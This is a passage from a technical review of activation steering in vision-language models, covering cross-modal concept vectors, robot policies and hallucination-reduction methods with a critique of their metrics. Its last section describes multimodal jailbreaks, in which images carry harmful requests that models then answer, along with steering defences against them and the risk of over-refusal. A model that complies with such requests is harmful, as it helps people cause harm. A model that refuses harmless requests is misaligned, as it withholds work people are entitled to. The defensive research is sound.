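| BLINK | Locating objects | +0.7 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | Counting | +2.7 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting | +0.9 | +4.3 |

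The difference of means gained 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.0 for sparse-autoencoder directions, 3.9 for classifier directions and 1.0 for prompting. Without CLEVR, its average gain falls to about 4.5 points. Idefics3 improved from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, but on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder, it started at 66.5% and gained only two points. Its low starting score on CLEVR may therefore reflect something other than an inability to count, such as the form of its answers. The vectors may also have a fairly general effect, since one for object attributes improved spatial answers.

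### Turning a word's vector into a picture

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested more directly whether words and pictures share directions. They took the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. They then adjusted a grey picture until its image-token activations, minus those of a plain grey image, pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. Using separate baselines for text and images removes a constant modality gap, as subtracting captions from captions does in CLIP.

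Optimising pixels can easily produce meaningless patterns that happen to match a vector. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built each picture from layers of coarse and fine detail, and randomly shifted it and added noise to it during optimisation. They then asked GPT-5, which was not used to make the pictures, what each one showed.

At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. It received the category as a hint, so random guessing would get a quarter of the seasons right. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It didn't recognise the pictures for famous people and nationalities at any layer. Some pictures also contained writing that described the concept, so a correct answer doesn't always mean the picture depicted it.

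These figures are lower bounds, because a failure could come from the optimisation rather than from a lack of shared directions. They are still evidence against the view that words and images share directions only in later layers. In Gemma's middle layers, however, recognition collapsed. The vectors for "apple" and "orange" in those layers were both closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. InternVL 3 8B showed neither problem. A text vector that works on image tokens at one layer may therefore fail at another, and the layers that work differ between models.

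### Contrasting two questions about one picture

A contrast can also come from changing the question while keeping the picture fixed. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed the question before the picture so that the image tokens could depend on it. For a picture of a red heart and a green triangle, they asked how many shapes were red and then how many were blue. The heart is relevant only to the first question. They subtracted the heart's activations under the second question from those under the first, and averaged these differences over many pictures. Because the pixels are identical in each pair, the heart's colour, shape and position largely cancel, and the resulting vector marks an object as the one the question refers to.

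Song and colleagues added this reference vector to an object's tokens, or subtracted it, across 15 consecutive layers of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. When an image contains one green shape and the model is asked how many there are, adding the vector to a blue cross should change the answer to two, and subtracting it from the green shape should change it to zero. These edits succeeded in about 60% of counting cases. They changed almost every answer to yes/no questions and to questions such as "What is to the left of the green circle?" Random vectors of the same length did worse. At high strength, though, they sometimes changed "one" to "zero" or "yes" to "no", probably by destroying the object's representation, so changing "one" to "two" is better evidence for the vector's meaning.

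Vectors from one kind of question mostly worked on the others, but the spatial vector transferred poorly to counting. Vectors from simple drawings also worked on 100 photographs of everyday scenes.

The question also changes the readings of colour and shape. Song and colleagues used centroid vectors like those of Savietto and colleagues and found that an instruction to focus on shape raised the shape readings more than the colour readings, while an instruction to focus on colour did the reverse. In late layers, a spatial question strengthened the colour and shape readings of the object it referred to. When they froze that object's tokens partway through the network, the model became less confident in the correct answer. But freezing stops all further changes to those tokens, so the loss of the stronger colour and shape readings may not be the only cause of the drop in confidence. The question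 cannot change these readings in a causal model that receives the picture first.

### Steering the last token

Deng and colleagues compared four kinds of visual concept in six models, working at the last token of the prompt. For each concept, they computed a difference of means from 100 pairs of pictures, added it at one layer with $\alpha = 1$, and asked GPT-4o whether the new description contained the concept. The table gives the success rate at the best layer, averaged over the models.

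| Concept | Positive pictures | Negative pictures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, such as fear | Photographs that convey it | Photographs that convey contentment | 75% |
| Object, such as a cat | Photographs with the object | The same photographs with it edited out | 59% |
| Style, such as cartoon | Pictures in that style | The original pictures | 26% |
| Abstract, such as peace | Stock photographs tagged with the word | Stock photographs tagged with its opposite | 25% |

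Style had some of the best-matched pairs and emotion had none, so pair quality doesn't explain the order. The prompts may explain part of the order. For emotions, the prompt asked the model to describe the emotional atmosphere, so the model was going to name an emotion anyway, whereas an added cat has to fit into a description of a picture that contains no cat.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects in a few layers and spread abstract concepts over many. Their experiments show which layers change the description when steered, but the model may store the concept in other layers. Steering the last token also leaves the image tokens unchanged, so it may change only the wording.

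Subtracting an object's vector made the model mention the object less often, but the raw score for the object's name rose enormously. Deng and colleagues interpret this rise as the model compensating for the missing concept. However, their measure does not compare the name's score with the scores of other words. If every word's score rose by 15, the measure would rise by a factor of about three million while all the probabilities stayed the same.

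A final experiment used geometry diagrams with and without the extra lines that help to solve a problem. Adding the difference vector between the two made words such as "parallel" more likely, but not "connect" or "extend". The models rarely proposed drawing a line, and accuracy rose by only 1.6 points in the best model.

### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model adapted to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear methods can read and steer physical quantities in one such model, OpenVLA-OFT. In their simulated task, a robot arm has to put two mugs on two plates, and the model plans eight actions at a time.

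A reading of a mug's present position is of limited use, because the robot's next actions may move it. So Jeong and colleagues trained a probe to predict the effect of a planned sequence of actions:

$$\Delta\psi = z^\top L\, s(\mathbf{u}).$$

Here $\psi$ is a quantity such as the mug's height, $z$ is the model's activation, $s(\mathbf{u})$ is a list of numbers summarising the actions, and $L$ is a learned matrix. For a fixed plan, the prediction is linear in the activation, but each plan has its own reading direction. On new episodes, the probe explained 90% to 98% of the variance in how far the mugs moved.

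To steer the model, Jeong and colleagues also used the derivatives of the network that turns activations into actions to find the change in $z$ that would most increase the predicted quantity. Moving along this direction raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 states. The white mug's height differed by 12.9 millimetres between strong negative and strong positive steering. The difference was 2.1 millimetres with the probe's direction alone and −2.2 millimetres with a fixed direction, even though that fixed direction accurately reads the mug's present height.

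This linearity is weaker than that of a colour vector that works on every photograph, because the direction has to be recomputed for each state. Any smooth network also responds steadily to a small enough step along its gradient. More notably, the probe's direction nearly matched the simulator's own gradient, and steering with the probe does not require the simulator.

Jeong and colleagues also steered the arm while it moved, recomputing the direction at each new plan. After 2.4 seconds, the arm was 11.8 centimetres from the white mug without steering, 9 with positive steering and 20 with negative. Steering towards the other mug shifted the arm's path by a few centimetres, but it still went to the white mug first. They tested one model on one task, and describe the experiments primarily as a proof of concept.

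## Steering vision-language models away from hallucination

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, such as a bench when the picture shows only a dog on a lawn. This error is called object hallucination. Steering can reduce it with little compute by adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes. The direction points from the activations behind false descriptions to those behind true ones. Such directions improve the standard hallucination scores, but some of the gains come partly from the model describing less.

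### POPE and CHAIR

**POPE** consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Half of the questions ask about objects that are in the picture, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy. The absent objects come in three sets of increasing difficulty: random objects, objects that are common across the photo collection, and objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model says "yes".

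**CHAIR** tests free description. The model describes photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have marked every object from 80 categories, and a program compares the objects in the caption with the marked ones. It gives two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

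Lower is better for both rates. Recall is the share of the marked objects that the caption mentions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a frisbee, a person and a car, and the caption mentions the dog, the frisbee, the person and a bench, in that order. One of the four mentioned objects is invented, and recall is 75%. If the model had stopped after the frisbee, both hallucination rates would be zero, but recall would fall to 50%.

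This matters because hallucination rates rise with caption length, with a sharp increase at around 80 tokens, as Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering Decoding*. CHAIR also does not count wrong colours, wrong positions or anything outside its 80 categories.

### VTI

*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced VTI (visual and textual intervention), which is a baseline for most later methods. It uses two directions, both computed from the same 50 examples.

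The visual direction starts from an observation about noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise to pictures, most of the vision encoder's features stayed stable, but about 15% varied a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of a picture reduced hallucination, while noise without averaging increased it. But averaging requires many passes for every picture, and it loses detail. So they compute the effect of averaging once and add it as a fixed vector:

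1. Make 50 copies of each example picture, each with a different random set of patches masked.
2. At every layer and patch position of the vision encoder, average the activations over the copies and subtract the activation for the intact picture.
3. Run PCA on these differences across the 50 pictures, and keep the first component.

The paper is unclear about how much of each picture is masked. The method section describes masking a few patches, but the listed mask ratio is 0.99. If that means 99% of each picture is hidden, the direction points towards activations for nearly blank pictures, which would be a surprising way to make the model's vision more reliable.

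The textual direction contrasts each picture's true caption with a version that includes invented objects. Language models wrote the false captions using lists of things that often occur together. Liu and colleagues subtract the false caption's last-token activation from the true caption's, and again reduce the 50 differences to one component. They then add the visual vector at every layer of the vision encoder and the textual vector at every layer of the language model.

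Steering raised POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% on LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% on InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% on Qwen-VL. All three models date from 2023, and several generations of stronger ones have followed. On MMHAL-Bench, a set of 96 questions that also covers attributes, counts and spatial relations, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 51% of LLaVA-1.5's answers with steering, down from 62% without it.

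The size of the POPE gain depends on the unsteered score. For the same model, *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 85.6% without steering and 84.9% with VTI, so there was no gain. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 81.4% to 85.8%. One cause of such differences is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. In Su and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.1% with greedy decoding and 81.5% with sampling. Decoding can't fully explain the differences, since Wu's and Zhang's groups both used greedy decoding. The wording of the question may also matter.

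On captions from LLaVA-1.5, VTI lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 51.0% to 35.8% and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 15.2% to 11.1%. Recall rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.8%. Because shorter captions would make the method look better, Liu and colleagues used weaker steering for this test (strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.9) to keep the lengths similar. The average length still fell from 102 to 94.

### How VTI shortens captions

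Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop. In their test on LLaVA-1.5, VTI reduced the average caption length from 98.7 to 80.3 and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 48.8% to 40.7%. Stronger steering reduced both hallucinations and caption length.

To see why, they measured how close the model is to stopping. A language model ends its answer by choosing a special end-of-text token, which competes with all the ordinary tokens at each step. Write $z_t(y)$ for the raw score of token $y$ at step $t$. The end-of-text margin is

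$$m_t = \max_{y \neq \text{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{end}).$$

At a margin of $m_t$, the most probable ordinary token is $e^{m_t}$ times as probable as stopping, which is about 20 times at a margin of 3 and less than three times at a margin of 1. With greedy decoding, the model stops as soon as the margin falls below zero. Zhang and colleagues fed the same fixed text to the model with and without steering, so that the margins could be compared at every position. The margin was consistently lower with VTI.

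They attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the contrasted inputs differ in more than truthfulness, so the direction also changes how the model writes. The caption pairs may well contribute to the problem. In the example pair that Liu and colleagues print, the true caption has about 130 words and the false one fewer than 80. If that is typical, the textual direction leads from the end of a short description to the end of a long one, where the model has less left to describe.

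Early stopping accounts for only part of the fall in CHAIR under VTI, and nobody has measured how large a part. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VTI works by stopping early rather than by correcting content, but early stopping can't explain the improvement they also found in accuracy on yes/no questions. In Liu and colleagues' results, captions from OPERA, a method that changes the decoding, were about as short as VTI's (95 against 94) but had a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 47.0%, compared with 35.8% for VTI.

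### MESA

Masking or blurring a picture changes many things about the model's answer at once. Zhang and colleagues' own method, MESA, tries to make a cleaner contrast. It learns a small disturbance of the image tokens that makes the model respond as if the picture were unclear, while changing as little else as possible.

A small network computes the disturbance from the image tokens. Let $P_\delta$ be the model's probabilities for the next token with the disturbance, $P_0$ those for the intact picture, and $P_k$ those for the picture after the $k$-th kind of damage, such as noise, blur, masking, shuffled pieces or removal of the whole picture. Training minimises

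$$L = \sum_k w_k\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_\delta \,\|\, P_k) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_\delta \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the weights $w_k$ are larger for damage that changes the answer more. The two terms pull in opposite directions, so they cover different tokens. The first compares the 50 most probable ones. The second leaves out the top few, because hallucinated words usually appear among them, and keeps the rest close to normal.

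The steering direction at each layer is the first principal component of the differences between undisturbed and disturbed activations. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to compare this method with VTI and with Nullu, a 2025 method that projects a set of hallucination directions out of the model instead of adding a vector.

| Model | Method | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> | Recall | Length |
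|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No steering | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL | No steering | 38.7 | 14.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-VL | VTI | 31.4 | 9.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL | Nullu | 34.2 | 10.3 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen-VL | MESA | 29.0 | 8.2 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

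The Qwen-VL result is the most convincing because invented objects became much rarer while recall stayed the same and the captions got slightly longer, so the model wasn't stopping early or leaving things out. On LLaVA-1.5, recall and length both fell a little. Nullu kept the length but made the model use rare words more often. Zhang and colleagues count this as another unwanted change, although a wider vocabulary isn't an error in itself.

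It is less clear why MESA works. With only the first term of the loss, which imitates damaged pictures, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 48.8% to 46.4%. With only the second term, which contains nothing about hallucination, it fell to 41.6%. Both terms together were far better than either alone, but the drop from the second term alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method isolates hallucination. A random disturbance of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

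MESA also makes the model less likely to report objects on POPE. Averaged over the three sets, LLaVA-1.5's precision rose from 78.9% to 89.1% while recall fell from 90.2% to 85.2%. This improves accuracy overall, but the model more often misses objects that are there.

### REVIS

VTI can also lower performance on tasks other than hallucination tests. Wu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model, and limited captions to 64 tokens. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 14% to 9%, but the score on MM-Vet, a set of 217 open-ended tasks that combine skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, fell from 70.2 to 56.4. Language generation declined most, followed by knowledge and recognition, while arithmetic improved slightly. Weaker steering might have lowered the score less, and Wu and colleagues developed a rival method. On LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, VTI lowered MM-Vet scores by only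 three or four points.

Their own method, REVIS, aims to strengthen what the model takes from the picture. The obvious direction is the difference that the picture makes. Let the model process a true caption with the picture and again without it, record the activation at the last token each time, and average the differences:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \text{mean}\left(h_{\text{picture, true}} - h_{\text{no picture, true}}\right).$$

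At low strengths this vector worked better than VTI. Above a strength of about 0.5 it quickly became unstable, and at about 0.7 both CHAIR scores dropped to zero, normally a perfect result, because the model produced empty answers or repeated itself endlessly.

Wu and colleagues blame the language prior, the model's tendency to guess what is likely without looking. They estimate it with no picture at all, by contrasting a false caption with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here":

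$$v_{\text{prior}} = \text{mean}\left(h_{\text{no picture, false}} - h_{\text{no picture, refusal}}\right).$$

In deep layers, the raw vector and the prior vector had a high cosine similarity, so adding the raw vector also strengthened the guessing. REVIS projects the prior out of the raw vector, using the same formula that removes age from a glasses direction. With the resulting vector, the model remained stable at strengths that had broken it before.

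REVIS also steers far less often than VTI. It uses a single layer, the deepest one at which the activations for correct answers are closer to the vector than those for wrong answers. At each token it measures the cosine similarity between the current activation and the vector, and adds the vector only if the similarity is unusually low. Both vectors come from 100 examples, and REVIS uses another 100 pictures to choose the layer and the similarity threshold.

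The table gives the results on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. MME is another general test, made up of yes/no questions.

| Measure | No steering | VTI | REVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, up to 64 tokens | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, up to 128 tokens | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, up to 512 tokens | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, up to 512 tokens | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| MM-Vet | 70.2 | 56.4 | 72.2 |
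| MME | 2,328 | 2,084 | 2,345 |

VTI's benefit disappears when captions can run to their natural length. REVIS does better and keeps the general scores. On POPE, it raised recall from 79.8% to 86.4%. The model therefore recognised more of the objects present, which fits the aim of strengthening vision.

The caption results are weaker evidence than they look. They come from 100 photographs, so the fall from 31% to 25% is a difference of six captions, and the standard error of a rate near 30% is about 4.6 points. Wu and colleagues tried six evenly spaced strengths from 1.0 to 2.0, which gave CHAIR<sub>S</sub> scores of 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29, and their main result uses the strength that gave 25. CHAIR<sub>I</sub> did not improve with long captions. Without the captions' length or recall, we can't tell whether REVIS made them shorter.

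Qwen2.5-VL did equally well without the threshold, but LLaVA-1.5 repeated itself endlessly without it. Even with the threshold, LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score dropped from 35.9 to 33.5. The choice of layer mattered throughout. Steering Qwen2.5-VL one layer earlier gave a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 32%, slightly worse than no steering.

### Activation Steering Decoding

While VTI, MESA and REVIS construct special inputs, Su and colleagues take the contrast from the model's own mistakes. The model describes 1,000 photographs, and they mark every sentence that mentions an absent object. They then take a difference of means, subtracting the average activation of tokens in the marked sentences from the average for tokens in the others. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of token with 82.5% accuracy, though this figure may be too high if tokens from the same sentence ended up in both the training and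 test data.

Adding the vector directly gave modest gains on POPE's COCO questions, at most 1.8 points. At a strength of 0.5, accuracy on the two other photo collections fell by 3 to 3.5 points. So Su and colleagues run the model twice per token, steering once towards truth and once towards hallucination, and combine the raw scores as

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z^+ - \alpha\,z^-.$$

Suppose "couch" scores 3 with positive steering and 2.5 with negative, while a hallucinated "table" scores 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined scores are 3.5 and 0. The gap between the words grows from 1 to 3.5, so a small shift of the activations is enough. Processing both runs as one batch adds 12% to 19% to the running time.

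On LLaVA-1.5, this reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 51.0% to 40.0%, with almost no loss of recall (82.8% to 82.0%). The MM-Vet score rose from 31.1 to 33.8. In Su and colleagues' plot of hallucination against caption length, the advantage was largest beyond 80 tokens. The gain on POPE again depended on the decoding method, at 5.7 points with sampling and 2.9 with greedy decoding.

### A different vector for each kind of question

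In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that getting a colour wrong and inventing a chair are the same kind of error, which is the assumption behind using a single hallucination vector. They sorted questions from two benchmarks into four groups by meaning and computed the difference between right and wrong answers in each group. In a two-dimensional plot, the four sets of differences formed separate clusters.

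The method stores one truthfulness vector per group of questions, labelled with the average embedding of those questions. For a new question, it retrieves the vector with the most similar label and combines it with a fixed visual vector. The visual vector is computed by contrasting a clear picture and a list of its real objects with a noisy picture and a list of wrong ones. The method adds both vectors only to the attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens) where the contrast is largest.

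Steering raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 565 to 660 out of 800 on the parts of MME that cover existence, number, position and colour. The 660 was measured with greedy decoding, and in a separate test the same model scored 605 with greedy decoding and no steering, so the fair comparison is a gain of 55 points, not 95. Choosing a vector for each question worked better than using a single average vector on all four parts, and the average vector made Qwen-VL worse at positions.

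Yin and colleagues also report a large drop in CHAIR<sub>S</sub> on LLaVA-1.5, from 51.0% to 30.8%. The choice of vector can't explain this drop, because the method chooses a vector based on the text of the question, and the captioning test uses the same request for every photograph. The drop must come from the attention heads, the strengths or the visual vector. The score rose to 34.2% without the visual vector and to 42.4% without the truthfulness vector.

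Scores on MM-Vet, which measures general ability, rose from 38.9 to 39.3 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.9 to 34.4 on Qwen-VL. The improvement on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, is less convincing because AMBER is one of the two sources of the vectors.

### A vector from a single picture

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, go to the other extreme. Their method, OSGA, makes one vector from one picture and uses it for everything. With a single example there is nothing to average, so they find the vector by optimisation:

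1. Let the model describe each of a set of pictures several times, and choose the picture whose captions vary most in their CHAIR score. This is a picture that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
2. Take a good caption $y^+$ and a bad one $y^-$ from the model's own attempts.
3. Adjust a vector $v$, added to all image tokens at one layer, to minimise

$$L(v) = -\sum_k \log P_v(y_k^+) - \sum_k \log\left(1 - P_v(y_k^-)\right) + \gamma\,\text{dist}(v, a),$$

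where $P_v$ is the probability of each token of the caption, given the ones before it, when the model runs with $v$. The last term keeps $v$ near an anchor $a$. To get the anchor, an image generator redraws the picture from the model's own caption, and Shi and colleagues subtract a multiple of the redrawn picture's features from a multiple of the original's. Anything that the caption invented appears only in the redrawn version.

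On 500 photographs, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 53.0% to 28.8% and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 14.0% to 7.7%. Recall also fell, from 81.0% to 77.3%, so part of the gain came from mentioning fewer objects. RLAIF-V, which retrains the model, reached a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 18.1% but a recall of only 59.2%.

A test of the first step shows that CHAIR<sub>S</sub> can be misleading on its own. Vectors from ten randomly chosen examples averaged a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 24.6%, slightly better than the 25.8% for the selected example. But their recall was 67.4%, against 77.6%, because they mostly made the model mention fewer things.

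Shi and colleagues acknowledge that OSGA suits free description better than questions with a fixed answer format. On yes/no tasks, the optimisation can easily overfit and produce a vector that makes the model always answer "yes" or always answer "no".

### Controls for a credible result

The next table compares the caption results, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column gives CHAIR<sub>S</sub> on newer models, except for OSGA, where it gives the average of the two CHAIR scores. VTI's figure in that column comes from Wu and colleagues.

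| Method | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, LLaVA-1.5 | Recall | Length | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | 51.0 → 35.8 | 75.2 → 76.8 | 102 → 94 | Qwen2.5-VL: 31 → 35 |
| MESA | 48.8 → 31.0 | 77.7 → 75.8 | 99 → 94 | – |
| REVIS | 54 → 30 | – | – | Qwen3-VL: 45 → 43; InternVL3.5: 30 → 23 |
| Activation Steering Decoding | 51.0 → 40.0 | 82.8 → 82.0 | – | – |
| Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering | 51.0 → 30.8 | – | – | Qwen2.5-VL: 47.4 → 43.2; InternVL3: 28.4 → 26.4 |
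| OSGA | 53.0 → 28.8 | 81.0 → 77.3 | – | Qwen2-VL: 14.9 → 13.3 |

The rows do not rank the methods, because the same model can score very differently in different groups' tests. Without steering, Qwen2.5-VL scores 31 in one group's test and 47.4 in another's, and that gap is larger than the change most of the methods produce on any newer model.

The most serious gap is in results on **current models**. Steering improves LLaVA-1.5 by 11 to 25 points, but later models mostly by only 2 to 7. Qwen3-VL still invents an object in 45% of its long captions, which leaves room for larger gains. LLaVA-1.5 may improve more because it makes many simple errors that one vector can correct. The newest models tested, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, date from 2025.

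Caption lengths need to match for each picture, not just on average. The strictest test would cut each unsteered caption to the length of the steered caption for the same picture and score both. Any remaining difference could not come from the steered captions stopping early.

CHAIR scores need to be reported with recall, because a model can avoid inventing objects by mentioning only the most obvious ones. POPE results likewise need both precision and recall, which together show whether the model recognizes objects more accurately or has only changed how often it says "yes".

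General benchmarks are informative only if they are run at the same steering strength as the hallucination test. Liu and colleagues used weaker steering for captions than for questions, which is reasonable for studying each effect, but someone who runs one model for all requests can't adjust the strength for each task. The unsteered model also has to use the same decoding and prompt as the steered one. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from greedy decoding alone will look like an effect of the vector.

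## Steering vision-language models towards safe answers

Developers usually build a vision-language model around a language model already trained to decline harmful requests. This training carries over only partly to pictures, so a model that declines a written request may comply when a picture supplies part of it. Steering can restore some of these refusals without retraining, but if it is too weak, the model still answers harmful requests, and if it is too strong, the model also declines harmless ones (over-refusal). *VSCBench* (2025) found major problems of both kinds across eleven widely used models. Some of the four remedies it examined made the models safer but less useful.

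### The shift that an image causes

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause in the activations of LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a set of requests with pictures that covers 13 categories, and 160 harmless requests from another dataset. They also made a text-only version of each request by replacing the picture with the model's own caption. The two versions mean roughly the same thing, so a difference between their last-token activations comes mainly from the picture.

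In the middle layers, linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless text with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy was only about 65% on the versions with pictures. A classifier trained on the text versions labelled about 95% of the harmless requests with pictures as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

The safety direction is a difference of means, computed from text alone:

$$s = \bar h_{\text{text, harmless}} - \bar h_{\text{text, harmful}}.$$

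The average shift in activations caused by the picture had a cosine similarity with $s$ above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered, and below 0.2 for those they declined. Blank pictures also moved activations somewhat in this direction, so the picture's content can't be the whole cause.

### ShiftDC

ShiftDC, the correction that Zou, Kang and colleagues propose, removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

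1. Ask the model to caption the picture with the request in mind.
2. Run the model on the request with the picture and on the request with the caption. Call the last-token activations $h_{\text{pic}}$ and $h_{\text{cap}}$, and the shift $m = h_{\text{pic}} - h_{\text{cap}}$.
3. Project the shift onto the safety direction and subtract the result:

$$h' = h_{\text{pic}} - \frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s.$$

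Suppose $s = (2,0)$, the caption gives $(-3,1)$ and the picture gives $(1,4)$. The shift is $(4,3)$, its part along $s$ is $(4,0)$, and the corrected activation is $(-3,4)$. The first coordinate now matches the caption's, while the second still comes from the picture. In general $h'\cdot s = h_{\text{cap}}\cdot s$, so the corrected activation has the same component along the safety direction as the caption's activation. If the caption leaves out what makes a picture harmful, ShiftDC therefore can't restore that information.

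The correction worked best when it started in the middle layers and continued to the last layer. Starting at the first layer gave the worst results.

The table gives refusal rates on MM-SafetyBench, averaged over its three kinds of picture. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. "Caption only" is a simplified version of an earlier method, ECSO, and always replaces the picture with a caption. The last two columns show the effect on MM-Vet, the test of general ability.

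| Model | Text only | With picture | Caption only | ShiftDC | MM-Vet, caption only | MM-Vet, ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51% | 38% | 56% | 60% | 30.5 → 25.4 | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 65% | 48% | 64% | 68% | – | – |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 47% | 36% | 53% | 57% | 20.4 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 20.5 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 53% | 39% | 56% | 58% | 33.9 → 30.5 | 33.9 → 33.7 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 51% | 33% | 51% | 55% | 40.9 → 30.3 | 40.9 → 39.7 |

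ShiftDC raised refusal by 19 to 22 points, but replacing the picture with a caption achieved most of that gain. ShiftDC's main advantage is that the model keeps the visual detail, so its general ability hardly changes.

These averages combine two different kinds of request. In the eight categories with plainly harmful content, such as fraud and hate speech, ShiftDC raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 59% to 91%. In four others, which cover legal, financial and health advice and government decisions, the model still answered more than 92% of requests. It also answered more than 82% of them when they were given as text alone, and ShiftDC can only restore refusals that the language model has already learned. Many of the answers in these four categories may not be very harmful, since the benchmark only expects the model to avoid political opinions or to admit that it isn't a qualified adviser.

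To check for over-refusal, Zou, Kang and colleagues asked four of the models whether harmless requests were harmful. The share of wrong answers rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is indirect evidence, because a model can judge a request harmless and still decline it. ShiftDC also adds computation at inference, because the model has to write a caption and process it before answering.

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents another way to correct the activations, which reduced a LLaVA 7B model's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2% at best.

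### Does the model overlook the harm?

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. In the data behind ShiftDC, the harmful part of each request is in the picture and the text is neutral, so a model might miss the harm because the picture is ambiguous. Wei and colleagues therefore studied requests whose text was openly harmful.

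Wei and colleagues found that the model's activations formed three separate groups: those for harmless requests, those for harmful requests it declined, and those for harmful requests it answered. Linear classifiers separated the three almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. Many of the harmful answers contained warnings about risk or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model represents the harm in the requests it answers but does not refuse them.

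Their correction, JRS-Rem, uses nearly the same formula as ShiftDC but a different direction, from the average declined request to the average answered one. It measures the shift relative to the request without the picture, so it needs no caption. They report that it made three models safer while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

Each of the two explanations may be right for the requests it was based on. But the classifiers alone can't show that a model uses its representation of harm. Savietto and colleagues' colour classifiers were also nearly perfect, yet steering along their directions usually left the answer unchanged. The warnings are better evidence, because they appear in what the model writes.

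### Steering only when needed

Subtracting a fixed amount of a "harmful" vector affects every request, including a question about a holiday photograph. ASTRA, by Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, adjusts the strength to each activation instead. Its vector comes from 16 pictures altered to provoke harmful answers. For each picture, the method finds the 15 image tokens that contribute most to such an answer, and subtracts the last-token activation with those tokens masked from the activation for the whole picture. The average of the differences is $v$. As the model writes its answer, ASTRA changes each new token's activation to

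$$h' = h - \alpha\,\|h\|\,\max\left(\cos(h-h_0,\,v),\,0\right)\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $h_0$ is the average activation over many ordinary inputs. As in CASteer's method for erasing concepts from image generators, activations with a negative reading stay as they are.

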